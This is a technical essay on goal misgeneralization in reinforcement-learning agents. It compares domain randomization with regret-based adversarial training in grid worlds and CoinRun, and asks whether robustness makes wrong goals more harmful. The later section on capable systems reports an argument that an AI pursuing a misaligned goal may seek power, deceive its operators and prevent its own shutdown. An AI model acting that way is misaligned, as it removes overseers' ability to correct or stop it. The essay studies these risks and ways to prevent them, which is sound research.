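| 1 in 1,000 | 1,560 | 11,700 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 156 | 1,170 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 16 | 117 |

With a share of 1 in 10,000, even the longest runs contained fewer distinguishing levels than the short runs with 1 in 1,000, and agents in those short runs had only begun to improve by the end. The results therefore don't rule out that a much longer run would correct the goal. They came from three random seeds and one environment, so they can't settle whether the total number of distinguishing levels matters or their share of each batch. Either way, an engineer with a fixed budget has the same practical problem, because dividing the share by ten means training about ten times as long to include the same number of these levels.

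The share of distinguishing levels needed also depends on how easily the network can pick up the proxy. The agents in these experiments see the maze as a stack of grids of zeros and ones, with one grid for the walls, one for the mouse, and so on. In the main Cheese on a Dish experiments, the researchers gave the cheese one grid and the dish six identical ones, to make the dish more conspicuous. With only one grid each, domain randomization was fairly resistant to the wrong goal even at small values of $\alpha$, but adding grids for the dish made it much more susceptible. The levels and rewards were the same in every version, and the extra grids added no information. A share that corrects one network's goal may therefore be too small for another network, or for the same network with a different view of the maze.

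## Training on the worst case by return and by regret

In the grid worlds, domain randomization stopped producing the wrong goal only when roughly 1% to 10% of the training levels were distinguishing. If distinguishing levels exist but are rarer than that, an engineer can have an adversary search for the levels where the agent does worst and train the agent on them. "Worst" can mean the lowest return or the highest regret, which is the difference between what the agent earns and what the best policy for that level would earn. An adversary that searches for low return tends to find levels that no policy could solve, while one that searches for high regret can find the levels that expose a wrong goal.

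### A hopeless level and an informative one

The regret of policy $\pi$ in level $\theta$ under the intended goal $R$ is

$$G^R(\pi;\theta)=\max_{\pi'}V^R(\pi';\theta)-V^R(\pi;\theta)$$

Regret is never negative, and it is zero when the policy does as well as possible in that level. The two objectives are

$$\text{maximin return:}\;\max_{\pi}\min_{\theta}V^R(\pi;\theta)\qquad\qquad\text{minimax regret:}\;\min_{\pi}\max_{\theta}G^R(\pi;\theta)$$

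Maximin return has the same objective as a robust MDP, except that it takes the worst case over whole levels instead of transition dynamics. For minimax regret, Abdel Sadek and colleagues cite a 1951 article by the statistician Leonard Savage.

Suppose the adversary in CoinRun can choose among three levels, and the agent always runs to the right-hand end. The coin is worth 1, and the returns are made up. In the third level, the agent sometimes touches the coin by accident.

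| Level | Best possible return | Agent's return | Agent's regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coin walled off (unsolvable) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Coin at the end | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0 |
| Coin elsewhere, but reachable | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.45 |

An adversary that minimizes return picks the unsolvable level. Every policy earns 0 there, so the agent learns nothing from training on it. An adversary that maximizes regret picks the level with the coin elsewhere, where the agent could earn almost twice as much by going for the coin.

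The objectives also rank finished agents differently. An agent that always goes for the coin earns the best possible return in all three levels, but its lowest return is 0, the same as that of the agent that runs to the end, so maximin return ranks them equally. Minimax regret ranks the agent that goes for the coin higher, because its highest regret is 0, compared with 0.45 for the other agent.

A wrong goal does lower the agent's return in the third level. This doesn't affect maximin training only because the return in the unsolvable level is even lower. Without that level, the lowest return would be 0.95 for the agent that goes for the coin and 0.50 for the other agent, so maximin training would favour the agent that goes for the coin. Dennis, Jaques and colleagues (2020) had already made the general argument about skills in *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment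 Design*. If the best possible return varies between levels, maximin training gives an agent no incentive to get a higher return in any level than the best it could get in the hardest one.

### Agents that learned nothing

Abdel Sadek and colleagues apply this argument to goals in their Theorem 4. Let $m$ be the best return that any policy can get in the hardest level:

$$m=\min_{\theta}\max_{\pi}V^R(\pi;\theta)$$

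If the agent can see which level it is in, any policy that earns at least $m$ in every level is optimal for maximin return. By the theorem, one of these optimal policies earns only the smallest achievable return of at least $m$ in each deployment level. If the level space includes an unsolvable maze, $m$ is 0. If rewards also can't be negative, every policy is optimal, including policies that go to the cheese, go to the corner or never move.

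To test maximin training, the researchers took three versions of methods designed for minimax regret and changed how the adversary scored levels, so that it kept those where the agent earned least. They ran these in Cheese in the Corner and in Keys and Chests, with five random seeds each. The adversaries soon filled their buffers, which hold the agent's training levels, with levels where the agent earned nothing.

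In Cheese in the Corner, about 80% of the levels in the buffer were unsolvable for most training distributions because walls cut the mouse off from the cheese, compared with about 18% of the ordinary corner mazes from which the adversary mostly drew. The buffer's share fell to about 50% at $\alpha=1$, where $\alpha$ is the share of distinguishing levels in the underlying distribution. The paper prints $\alpha=0$ here, which must be a misprint, because it describes the proportion of unsolvable levels as falling while $\alpha$ rises, and its explanation fits only $\alpha=1$. It explains that walls block cheese in the corner more easily than cheese elsewhere, where only about 7% of mazes are unsolvable, so the adversary has more trouble finding unsolvable mazes when the cheese can be anywhere.

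The agents failed in both distinguishing and ordinary levels. Abdel Sadek and colleagues suspect that the agents never earned any reward in the levels the adversary chose, so PPO had nothing to learn from. The same would be true of the solvable levels in the buffer, because a mouse that never finds the cheese gets the same reward whether or not there is a path to it.

This experiment shows a breakdown in training, not goal misgeneralization in the sense used so far. Langosco and colleagues require the agent to keep its capabilities while it pursues the wrong goal, but these agents failed even in ordinary levels. Theorem 4 is named for the claim that maximin training is "susceptible to goal misgeneralization", but its proof only constructs a policy with a low return and never shows that this policy pursues the proxy goal. The claim is still correct when there is an unsolvable level and no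 reward is negative, because every policy is then optimal for maximin return, including one that is optimal for the proxy goal.

An engineer could remove the unsolvable mazes, and maximizing the lowest return would then rule out the wrong goal in this environment. In a 13-by-13 grid, the mouse can reach the cheese in any solvable maze within the episode's 128 steps. With a discount factor of 0.999, the best return in a solvable maze is therefore at least $0.999^{127}\approx0.88$. A policy that maximizes its lowest return would have to earn at least 0.88 in every solvable maze, which a mouse that ignores the cheese can't do.

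Training might still stall because the adversary could fill its buffer with solvable mazes that a beginner never solves. Removing unsolvable levels also isn't enough when the best possible return varies widely among the solvable ones. In the earlier example with endless monsters, an agent could miss half the reward in the easier environment without lowering its worst-case return.

### Why low regret everywhere rules out the wrong goal

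Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove the guarantee for minimax regret in their Theorem 2, assuming that the agent observes which level it is in. One policy can then act optimally in every level. That policy has zero regret everywhere, so the lowest achievable maximum regret is zero.

Now suppose that training returns a policy $\pi$ whose maximum regret is within a tolerance $\varepsilon$ of the lowest achievable. Since the lowest is zero, $\pi$ has a regret of at most $\varepsilon$ in every level. Its average regret is then at most $\varepsilon$ over any mixture of levels, including the mixture in deployment:

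$$V^R(\pi;\Lambda^{\text{dep}})\;\ge\;\max_{\pi'}V^R(\pi';\Lambda^{\text{dep}})-\varepsilon$$

This result doesn't depend on the share of distinguishing levels in training. A tolerance of 0.02 on average return allowed a policy that lost more than 0.8 in deployment, but the same tolerance on minimax regret limits the loss to at most 0.02. This rules out the mouse that loses 0.9 by going to the wrong corner of the small grid, even if that grid would come up only once in a million training levels.

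If the adversary is imperfect but always finds levels whose regret is within $\eta$ of the highest, the possible loss in deployment rises from $\varepsilon$ to $\varepsilon+\eta$. Abdel Sadek and colleagues also prove a converse, that any policy within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible return for every mixture of levels is an approximate minimax-regret policy. A method that reliably prevents goal misgeneralization throughout a level space therefore produces such a policy, even if its designers didn't aim to minimize regret.

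But the guarantee covers only mixtures of levels that the adversary can choose. If the adversary can choose only levels with the coin at the end, a policy optimal for the proxy goal has zero regret in all of them, yet it may still run past a coin placed elsewhere in deployment. Minimax regret shares this limitation with robust MDPs and domain randomization.

A similar limitation applies outside reinforcement learning. *Minimax Regret Optimization for Robust Machine Learning under Distribution Shift* (Agarwal and Zhang, 2022) considers test data that come from reweighting the training data. Giving rare examples more weight can make up for their rarity, but it can't add a kind of example that the training data lack.

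### When the agent can't see which level it is in

The proof of Theorem 2 assumes that some policy has no regret in any level. Such a policy may not exist if two levels look the same to the agent but require different actions. *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design* (Beukman, Coward and colleagues, 2024) shows that training can then stagnate, because the adversary keeps choosing levels in which the agent can't reduce its regret further.

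In an example from Beukman and colleagues, some levels are T-shaped mazes that give a reward of 1 for reaching the goal and −1 for failing. The others are ordinary mazes that give 0.9 for reaching the goal and 0 for failing. If the agent can't tell which arm of the T leads to the goal, it can do no better than guess, so its average return is 0. Its regret is 1, because a policy that happened to choose the correct arm every time would get 1. An agent that fails in every ordinary maze has a regret of only 0.9. The adversary therefore keeps choosing T-shaped mazes, where more practice doesn't help, and the agent may never learn to solve the ordinary ones.

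A wrong goal could survive in the same way. If running past the coin costs the agent 0.9 and some other level has an unavoidable regret of 1, the adversary has no reason to choose the level with the moved coin. Abdel Sadek and colleagues account for this by adding a term to the possible loss:

$$V^R(\pi;\Lambda^{\text{dep}})\;\ge\;\max_{\pi'}V^R(\pi';\Lambda^{\text{dep}})-\varepsilon-g$$

Here $\pi'$ ranges over policies that have no more information than the agent does. The term $g$ is the lowest achievable maximum regret over all mixtures of levels, minus the lowest achievable regret in deployment. If deployment contains only ordinary mazes with a visible goal, $g$ is $1-0=1$. This is more than the 0.9 at stake, so the guarantee rules nothing out.

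Beukman and colleagues propose a stricter objective, Bayesian level-perfect minimax regret, and an algorithm for it called ReMiDi. The objective selects the minimax-regret policies that also act sensibly in levels a regret-maximizing adversary would neglect. In their experiments, ReMiDi kept learning after ordinary regret-based training had stagnated. Abdel Sadek and colleagues expect a refinement of this kind to restore the guarantee against wrong goals, but they didn't test it. In their grid worlds the agent sees the whole level, and the problem is more pressing in games where it sees only part of a level at a time.

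### Searching for levels with high regret

Unsupervised environment design means training an agent on levels that an algorithm chooses or builds for it. In PAIRED, the version that Dennis and colleagues introduced, an adversary builds levels for two agents, the protagonist and the antagonist, and aims to maximize the antagonist's return minus the protagonist's. The adversary gains nothing from an unsolvable level because both agents fail, so it has to build levels that the antagonist can solve but the protagonist can't yet. As the protagonist improves, the adversary must make the levels more complex. Dennis and colleagues report that agents trained with PAIRED learned more complex behaviour, and did better in unfamiliar environments, than agents trained with domain randomization or against an adversary that minimized return.

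PAIRED might still fail to detect a wrong goal that both agents share. If both have learned to run to the right-hand end, both miss a moved coin, and the difference in their returns is zero. The adversary can detect this mistake only when the antagonist gets the coin more often than the protagonist.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues used two other methods, which keep a buffer of 4,096 levels. Robust prioritized level replay, or PLR⊥, works as follows:

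1. The computer draws a batch of new levels from the training distribution. The agent plays them without learning from them, and the computer estimates its regret in each.
2. The buffer keeps the levels with the highest estimated regret, old or new, and drops the rest.
3. In about one cycle out of three, the computer draws the batch from the buffer instead, favouring high-regret levels. The agent plays these, PPO updates its policy, and the computer updates the regret estimates.

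If one level in 10,000 has its cheese away from the corner, about one in 39 batches of 256 new levels includes such a level. Domain randomization trains the agent on that level once, whereas PLR⊥ can keep it in a buffer and replay it until the agent does well on it.

The second method, ACCEL, also edits levels. After each round of training, it makes twelve random changes to each level just used, estimates the agent's regret on the edited levels, and adds those with high regret to the buffer. In the main maze experiments, each change added a wall, removed a wall, or moved the mouse's starting square. The changes never moved the cheese, so ACCEL couldn't turn an ordinary corner maze into a distinguishing one. But once it found a maze with the cheese elsewhere, it could make many copies with different walls.

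These methods need more simulation than domain randomization, since the agent also plays levels it doesn't learn from. For every step used in training, both methods simulate about two more. In the two cheese environments, a training run took about 80 minutes instead of 40. The extra simulation probably doesn't explain their advantage, at least in Cheese on a Dish, where even much longer training with domain randomization didn't match most of the regret-based methods.

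### Estimating the best possible return

To calculate regret, the computer needs to know the best possible return in each level. Abdel Sadek and colleagues compared two estimates. The max-latest estimator uses only what the agent has achieved:

$$\hat G_{\text{max-latest}}(\pi;\theta)=\hat V_{\max}(\theta)-\hat V_{\text{latest}}(\pi;\theta)$$

where $\hat V_{\max}(\theta)$ is the highest return the agent has ever got in the level, and $\hat V_{\text{latest}}(\pi;\theta)$ is the average return of its current policy there. The oracle-latest estimator replaces $\hat V_{\max}(\theta)$ with the true best return. In a maze where the shortest path to the cheese is $d$ steps long, this is $\gamma^{d-1}$, which a standard graph algorithm can find. In Keys and Chests, the computer had to compare 21,600 possible orders of collecting keys and opening chests. Engineers can't usually do this outside a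 small grid world, so the oracle serves to show what better estimates would achieve.

Suppose the cheese is 20 steps away and the mouse always goes to the corner. The best possible return is $0.999^{19}\approx0.98$, so the oracle gives a regret of 0.98. If the mouse has never found the cheese, both terms in the max-latest estimate are 0, and the level looks the same as one with no path to the cheese. If the mouse reaches the cheese once by chance, even after 60 steps, $\hat V_{\max}$ becomes $0.999^{59}\approx0.94$. When the mouse then ignores the cheese again, the estimated regret rises to nearly the true value. The max-latest estimator therefore works if the agent sometimes achieves the intended goal by luck.

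### Results in the three grid worlds

The researchers trained agents with every combination of the two methods and the two estimators, using eight random seeds in Cheese in the Corner, three in Cheese on a Dish and five in Keys and Chests. In each environment, at least some regret-based methods prevented the wrong goal when distinguishing levels were too rare for domain randomization to prevent it. In Cheese in the Corner, all four combinations worked when 1% of levels were distinguishing, and some worked at lower percentages. Domain randomization had needed about 10%.

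ACCEL with the oracle worked best. It was highly resistant to the wrong goal in all three environments at every nonzero share of distinguishing levels tested, down to one in 100,000. At that lowest share, a whole run would have included only about 16 newly drawn distinguishing levels. Domain randomization would have included about as many, and it left the wrong goal in place.

The adversary's choices help explain the difference. Except in one case in Keys and Chests, the adversaries trained the agent on distinguishing levels more often than those levels occurred in the underlying distribution. As distinguishing levels became rarer, the adversaries chose them less often, and each method eventually failed. Theorem 2 does not imply such a threshold because it assumes that the adversary can choose any level at any time, whereas PLR⊥ and ACCEL have to come across a distinguishing level first.

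The regret-based methods were also less affected by a conspicuous proxy. The extra grids for the dish, which had undermined domain randomization in Cheese on a Dish, made little difference to them, and the adversaries chose distinguishing levels about as often as before. This makes sense because regret depends on how much reward the agent misses, regardless of which feature it follows instead.

Low regret during training didn't always carry over to new cheese positions. In the maze with 122 cheese positions, agents trained with the better methods reached the cheese in more of them, but some agents still failed in certain positions. When the distinguishing mazes had the cheese only near the corner, the adversaries again chose these mazes far more often than domain randomization would have, but this prevented the wrong goal only in some cases. The test in that experiment put the cheese anywhere,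 so it included levels the adversary couldn't have chosen, and Theorem 2 doesn't cover those levels.

### Why Keys and Chests went wrong

In Keys and Chests, ACCEL with the max-latest estimator did worse than domain randomization. An agent that has learned to collect every key wastes time in the distinguishing levels, which have 10 keys and 3 chests. But the max-latest estimator detects this only if the agent has done much better in the same level before.

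This rarely happens by luck, because the agent would have to collect a few keys, ignore the others and quickly find the three chests. If it has always collected the extra keys first, its highest return and its current return are both low, so the estimated regret is small. In a level with ten chests, an agent holding a key is much more likely to come across a chest by accident, so the max-latest estimator has better examples. Because the estimated regret was small in the distinguishing levels, the adversary did not choose them more often than they came up in the underlying distribution.

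ACCEL suffered more than PLR⊥ from these poor estimates. Abdel Sadek and colleagues suggest that its greater flexibility hurt it, because ACCEL generates variations of whatever levels the estimator ranks highly. With exact regret, ACCEL overcame the wrong goal in the same environment, which indicates that the estimator caused the failure, not the minimax regret objective.

Even the true regret can be small when the proxy only slows the agent down. If collecting extra keys delays the opening of each of the three chests by 50 steps, the agent loses about 0.15 out of a possible return of nearly 3. It loses more if the episode's 128 steps run out before it opens the last chest. An adversary with limited information has a weaker signal here than in the maze, where a mouse that misses the cheese loses the entire return.

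### Moving the walls or moving the cheese

All the successes described so far started from at least a few distinguishing levels. Abdel Sadek and colleagues also trained agents without any, which tests most directly whether varying the dynamics can correct a wrong goal. Adding or removing a wall changes which moves succeed, and therefore changes the transition dynamics. An adversary that edits walls can thus search a huge range of dynamics for those where the agent's regret is highest.

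Standard ACCEL did this in Cheese in the Corner and still left the wrong goal in place when the cheese was in the corner of every maze. Exact regret estimates couldn't have helped, because the shortest path to the corner is also the shortest path to the cheese wherever the walls are. If the walls block every path, all policies earn 0. A mouse that always takes the shortest path to the corner therefore has zero regret in every maze the adversary can build. Editing the walls can improve how the mouse navigates but can't reveal that it has the wrong goal.

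The researchers then varied what the edits could change. Each version of ACCEL made twelve edits at a time. The table describes the versions for Cheese in the Corner.

| Version | Edits | Can it move the cheese out of the corner when $\alpha=0$? |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | Twelve changes to the walls or the mouse's starting square | No |
| Constant | Eleven such changes, then the cheese goes to a random square with probability $\alpha$ and otherwise to the corner | No |
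| Binomial | Each edit has a 1 in 12 chance of replacing the cheese as in the constant version, and otherwise changes the walls or the start | No |
| Unrestricted | Eleven changes to the walls or the start, then the cheese goes to a random square | Yes |

When the training distribution had no distinguishing levels, only the unrestricted version could fill its buffer with them. It did so with either regret estimator, and it could prevent the wrong goal even at $\alpha=0$. In Keys and Chests, the corresponding edit randomly made either keys or chests plentiful.

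The success probably came mostly from the edit rather than from the search for regret. Moving the cheese to a random square nearly always puts it outside the corner, so even an adversary that chose edited mazes at random would have given the agent plenty of practice with moved cheese. Abdel Sadek and colleagues didn't test such an adversary. They describe the unrestricted version as a baseline and expected it to do about as well as training only on distinguishing levels, which had also worked with domain randomization.

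The search for regret matters more when distinguishing levels are rare but present. The identity version did better than the constant version there, even though, of the two, only the constant version could move the cheese. Suppose $\alpha$ is 1% and the buffer contains a maze with the cheese in the middle. The identity version keeps the cheese there in every copy and changes the surroundings. The constant version returns the cheese to the corner in 99% of copies, so those copies are no longer distinguishing levels. The binomial version leaves the cheese in place in about 35% of copies, since $(11/12)^{12}\approx0.35$, and its results fell between the other two.

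Wall edits therefore help once the cheese has moved. They give the agent many different mazes in which going to the corner is a mistake, so it is harder to succeed by memorizing a few routes. As long as the cheese stays in the corner, the same changes to the dynamics do not correct the wrong goal.

### Using regret outside a grid world

To use these methods, engineers must be able to train in distinguishing levels once the adversary finds them, but they don't have to know the proxy goal or recognize such a level in advance. Abdel Sadek and colleagues argue that this requirement is often realistic, because simulators and learned models can produce a wide range of situations. They accept that another approach may be necessary if none of the levels available before deployment is distinguishing.

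The range of situations still depends on people's choices or on the data behind a generator. The researchers could easily think of the edit that moved the cheese because they knew that the cheese was the goal and that its position was the problem. An engineer who hasn't noticed the correlation may not allow the edit that would break it. A generator trained on recordings in which the coin is always at the end may rarely or never put it anywhere else. Searching more thoroughly won't help if the necessary levels are missing.

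The reward also has to be correct in unusual levels. This requirement is stronger than it is for domain randomization, because a regret-maximizing adversary amplifies errors in the reward along with correct feedback. If a bug gave the mouse a reward of 1 for touching a certain wall in one maze out of 10,000, it could add at most 0.0001 to the average return under domain randomization. But a mouse that doesn't touch the wall may have a regret close to 1 in that maze, so the adversary would keep choosing the maze until the mouse had learned to exploit the bug. Abdel Sadek and colleagues acknowledge that reward functions may be wrong in such corner cases, and suggest that future methods could treat the intended goal as uncertain there instead of trusting the reward completely.

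Better estimates of regret and more reliable training would remove some of the failures in the grid worlds. Abdel Sadek and colleagues suggest estimating the best possible return with a second agent, as in PAIRED, or with a network that predicts returns. They also cite work by Monette and others (2025) on regret-based methods that converge more reliably. Rutherford and others (2024) proposed choosing levels by how much an agent can learn from them, but Abdel Sadek and colleagues knew of no study that had tested this method on goal misgeneralization.

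They are optimistic about more capable systems, because a system that is better at solving problems should also be better at finding or building levels that expose another agent's mistakes. That would help when distinguishing levels are rare or regret estimates are poor. If a kind of level is missing entirely, it would help only if the adversary could also change what its designers had kept fixed.

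## Whether robustness makes a wrong goal more reliably achieved

A mouse that trains in mazes with changing walls gets better at finding its way. But if the cheese was always in the corner during training, the mouse may still head for the corner when the cheese is somewhere else, and its better navigation could make it reach the wrong place more often. Robust training does harm in this way only if it leaves the wrong goal in place, the agent achieves that goal more often as a result, and the outcome is worse than it would have been with a less robust agent. Theory and experiments support the claim that the wrong goal stays in place when no training level distinguishes it from the intended one. There is much less evidence about how often the agent then achieves it, or how much damage this does.

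### What would count as evidence

| Claim | Agents to compare | What to measure |
|---|---|---|
| The wrong goal stays in place | Agents from ordinary and from robust training | Which goal they head for in distinguishing levels |
| The agent achieves it more often | Agents from both kinds of training that pursue the same wrong goal | How often they complete it under unfamiliar dynamics |
| The outcome is worse | The same agents | Everything the designers care about, including accidents |

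Someone who only counts failures can mix up these claims. Suppose two CoinRun agents both ignore the coin, and under unfamiliar gravity one survives as far as the coin in 50% of levels and the other in 80%. An observer who counts how often each agent runs past the coin may conclude that the second has a worse goal, when it is only better at staying alive. The observer can avoid this mistake by testing both agents under easy physics, or by counting only the levels in which they get as far as the coin.

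*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* applies the term "goal misgeneralization" only if an agent in a new situation is robustly capable of achieving the wrong goal it pursues there. An agent that wrongly heads for the end wall but falls into a pit on the way doesn't qualify. If robust training keeps it out of the pit, its behavior counts as goal misgeneralization, even though its goal hasn't changed.

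CoinRun's reward can't show whether an outcome is worse than failure, because an agent that misses the coin earns 0 whether it reaches the wall or dies in a pit. A test of harm needs penalties or a separate measure of damage.

### Accidents and wrong goals

Brittle agents also cause harm. A walking robot that falls on someone hurts them whatever its goal was. Suppose an agent has the wrong goal with probability $w$, and completes whatever goal it has with probability $p$. Completing the intended goal is worth $B$, completing the wrong one costs $H$, and failing to complete either costs $A$ in accidents. The expected value is

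$$p\left[(1-w)B-wH\right]-(1-p)A$$

and raising $p$ lowers it when

$$w>\frac{A+B}{B+H}$$

If $B=1$, $H=5$ and accidents do no harm, greater reliability makes the average outcome worse once the chance of a wrong goal exceeds 1/6. If an accident does 2 units of harm, the chance must exceed 1/2. If an accident does 5 units of harm, as much as achieving the wrong goal, greater reliability never makes the average outcome worse. In the earlier example with two routes to the end of a level, robust training increased the loss under adverse physics only because falling into the pit did no harm.

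The calculation assumes that robust training changes $p$ but not $w$, and that the agent is equally good at both goals. Even so, it shows that people who disagree about robustness are likely to differ over the sizes of $A$ and $H$. Someone thinking of warehouse robots may assume a large $A$ and a modest $H$, while someone thinking of very capable AI systems may expect $H$ to be far larger than the harm from any accident.

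### Capabilities that serve the wrong goal

Writing about very capable systems in *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022), Ngo, Chan and Mindermann expect the way policies generalize to matter more as they learn from fewer examples, because their behaviour on complex tasks will then depend more on situations unlike their training data. Abdel Sadek and colleagues paraphrase the argument about robustness as saying that techniques that make capabilities more robust without preventing goal misgeneralization could worsen outcomes, since the system would use its greater capabilities to pursue an incorrect goal.

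The argument holds only if the harm from the wrong goal is large compared with the harm from accidents. Langosco and colleagues give a reason to expect this in advanced systems. A system that competently pursues a misaligned goal may seek power or deceive its operators to achieve that goal, and it might prevent them from shutting it down. An agent that often fails at what it attempts would presumably be easier to stop. But this prediction is about systems far more capable than those in the coin and maze experiments, and the CoinRun agent's behavior is not evidence for or against it.

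Brittleness can also serve as a warning. Engineers who see an agent fall into pits during testing will probably keep working on it, whereas an agent that passes every test may go into wide use. Brown and Young similarly say that goal misgeneralization can produce agents that perform well in training and evaluation but behave unexpectedly once deployed. So even if robust training doesn't increase the harm per agent, it could increase the number of agents that do harm. That increase would come from people's confidence in the agents, and better tests of the agents' goals would reduce it.

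### When a proxy uses up what it leaves out

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, show mathematically how pursuing an incomplete goal can become harmful. They describe the state of the world by $L$ attributes, each with a lower bound. A person's utility $U$ rises with every attribute. A constraint $C(s)\le 0$ limits which states are possible, and $C$ also rises with every attribute, so at some point increasing one attribute means decreasing another. The person gives a robot a proxy utility that depends on only $J<L$ of the attributes. The robot then changes the world step by step until the proxy utility can rise no further.

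Their first theorem states that if this process settles on a final state, every omitted attribute is at its lower bound in that state. If one were higher, the robot could reduce it slightly and use the freed resources to increase an attribute that the proxy includes.

One of their examples is a system that recommends content. The designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of the content and the well-being of the community. True utility is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares can't exceed 100. The proxy includes only revenue and engagement. With an invented starting point and lower bounds of zero, the system could pass through these states:

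| State | Revenue | Engagement | Diversity | Well-being | Proxy utility | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 3 | 3 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 18 |
| Balanced | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| Proxy at its maximum | 7.07 | 7.07 | 0 | 0 | 14.14 | 14.14 |

True utility rises at first, then falls below its starting level, while proxy utility keeps rising. The designers would have been better off with an agent that broke down halfway than with one that finished.

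The second theorem gives two conditions under which true utility falls below any chosen level. First, for every level of utility, the states that satisfy the constraint and reach that level must form a closed and bounded set. Roughly, this means that changing the world too far in any direction is either impossible or undesirable. Second, the lower bound of some omitted attribute must be low enough.

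Neth, in *Against Proxy Optimization*, argues that these conditions don't quite identify when proxies fail. Neth's example has two features, happiness $x$ and beauty $y$, with lower bounds of zero and the constraint $2^x+2^y\le 20$. True utility is $x+y$ and the proxy is $x$ alone. Maximizing the proxy leads to $x\approx4.25$ and $y=0$. This lowers true utility from 6 to 4.25 for someone who started with 3 of each, but raises it slightly, from 4 to 4.25, for someone who started with 2 of each. The lower bound on beauty limits the damage. Neth also objects that the second theorem excludes any utility function with a limit to how bad things can get, although proxies can clearly fail in such cases too.

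Neth's replacement condition, Actual Balance, holds when some omitted feature starts above its minimum and every possible state with that feature at its minimum is worse than the starting state. The first theorem then implies that pushing a proxy to its maximum leaves things worse than doing nothing. Actual Balance is easier to check against a real case than the original condition, but it concerns only the end of the process, not how soon true utility starts to fall.

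Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell model a misspecified reward, in which a person writes down an incomplete objective. But their theorems depend only on what the robot maximizes, so they also apply to a wrongly learned goal that meets the same assumptions. The goal learned in CoinRun doesn't meet them, because reaching the end wall uses up nothing needed to get the coin, and the agent can't achieve the goal any further once it is there. The key-collecting agent comes closer, because every step it spends on a useless key is one it can't spend on a chest. Abdel Sadek and colleagues cite the model when they write that optimizing a misspecified goal often leads to arbitrarily low return. That holds for goals that have no natural stopping point and compete with everything else for resources, but it doesn't follow for proxy goals in general.

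A preference for a means can do much more harm when the agent can pursue that means indefinitely. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) gives an example in which the designers' proxy reward partly rewards an intermediate goal. An agent that stays there can earn an average of a twentieth of the final goal's reward per step. An agent that reaches the final goal earns the full reward, but must then spend a very long time in a state where it earns little. An agent that maximizes its average reward therefore never moves on to the final goal. The reward is wrong in this example, so it isn't goal misgeneralization. But an agent that had learned to value keys for their own sake might get stuck in the same way in a maze that never ran out of them, and the better it was at finding keys, the less often it would open a chest by accident.

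Greater robustness also differs from the greater optimization in the model. Robust training prepares an agent for disturbances but often reduces its performance under normal conditions, as it did for Iyengar's robust policies. A robust agent with a harmful proxy might therefore do less damage than an ordinary agent under normal conditions, but more when disturbances occur.

If capability makes a wrong goal more harmful, one response is to limit capability. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) lists Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's work among several proposals to limit optimization power when objectives may be misspecified. For robustness, this would mean deliberately leaving an agent brittle, which is hard to recommend if its accidents are dangerous.

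### What the existing experiments measure

Abdel Sadek and colleagues come closest to measuring whether adversarial training makes agents achieve a wrong goal more reliably. They plot proxy scores for agents that had only seen cheese in the corner during training, under both domain randomization and regret-based adversarial training. If adversarial training increases reliability, its agents should reach the corner more often when the cheese is elsewhere. But the researchers don't discuss or quantify the difference between methods for these agents, so whether adversarial training raised their proxy scores is an open question.

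A large difference would be surprising in this test anyway, because agents from every method already did well in the ordinary corner mazes and had little room to improve. The test mazes also had the same density of walls as the training mazes, whereas the benefits of robustness should appear mostly under unfamiliar conditions. Walls also limit the score. When the cheese is elsewhere, the corner itself is a wall in about a quarter of the mazes. If walls cut the mouse off from an open corner about 18% of the time, as in the ordinary mazes, even a perfect corner-seeker would average only about $0.75\times0.82\approx0.6$. A better test would give the trained agents mazes with a higher density of walls than in training, or with a slippery floor.

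Robustness training probably makes a robot achieve a wrong goal more reliably, though the evidence is indirect. The simulated robots that Pinto and colleagues trained against an adversary generally kept more of their reward when mass and friction changed. Better balance and grip would help a robot as much with a wrong goal as with the intended one, as long as both required the same movements.

Skill at pursuing the wrong goal reduces the intended return in some environments but not others. In Cheese on a Dish, the episode ends as soon as the mouse reaches either the cheese or the dish, and in distinguishing levels the computer places both at random by the same rule. A mouse that wanders aimlessly is as likely to reach the cheese first as the dish, while a skilled dish-seeker gets the cheese only when it is on the way. This follows from the rules of the game, and Shah and colleagues measured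 a similar effect in an agent that followed the anti-expert and scored far below a random policy. But the CoinRun agent, which runs past coins, still got slightly more of them than an untrained policy did, because its route takes it through the whole level.

These comparisons are all between skilled and unskilled behaviour. They show that competence at a wrong goal can be worse than incompetence, but isn't always. Finding out what robust training adds would require comparing two trained agents with the same wrong goal but different robustness.

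### The missing two-by-two test

The CoinRun experiments varied the level layout in every training run but kept the physics fixed. The wall edits in Abdel Sadek and colleagues' mazes changed the dynamics, but there was no comparison group whose walls never changed. The missing test would vary the physics and the position of the coin separately.

Four groups of CoinRun agents would be enough to test this. All would train on varied layouts, for the same number of steps and with the same reward for the coin. Gravity, jump height and monster speed would vary from level to level for two groups and stay fixed for the other two. Within each pair, one group would train with the coin always at the end of the level, and the other with the coin at a random reachable place. Every agent would then play new levels with the coin off its usual route, under both familiar and unfamiliar physics. Repeating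 the test with the coin hidden would show how often each agent touches it by accident.

| Training | Prediction if varied physics improves only skill | Prediction if any variety helps to teach the goal |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed physics, coin at the end | Ignores the coin and often dies under new physics | The same |
| Varied physics, coin at the end | Ignores the coin and reaches the end more often | Goes for the coin more often |
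| Fixed physics, coin moved | Goes for the coin and often dies under new physics | The same |
| Varied physics, coin moved | Goes for the coin and usually gets it | The same |

The two views make different predictions only for the group with varied physics and the coin at the end. A third possibility for that group is that varied physics might make the agents even less likely to pursue the coin, because "keep going right" is a simple rule that works however far the character jumps. The argument from equal returns doesn't rule out any of these results, because it implies that the reward can't favour the coin over the wall in that group, but inductive bias still could.

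To measure harm in the same test, the researchers could put something fragile at the end of the level, never penalize the agents for breaking it during training, and count both breakages and deaths in the test. If robust training makes outcomes worse, agents trained with varied physics and a fixed coin should break the object more often than those trained with fixed physics, and the extra breakages should outweigh the deaths they avoid.

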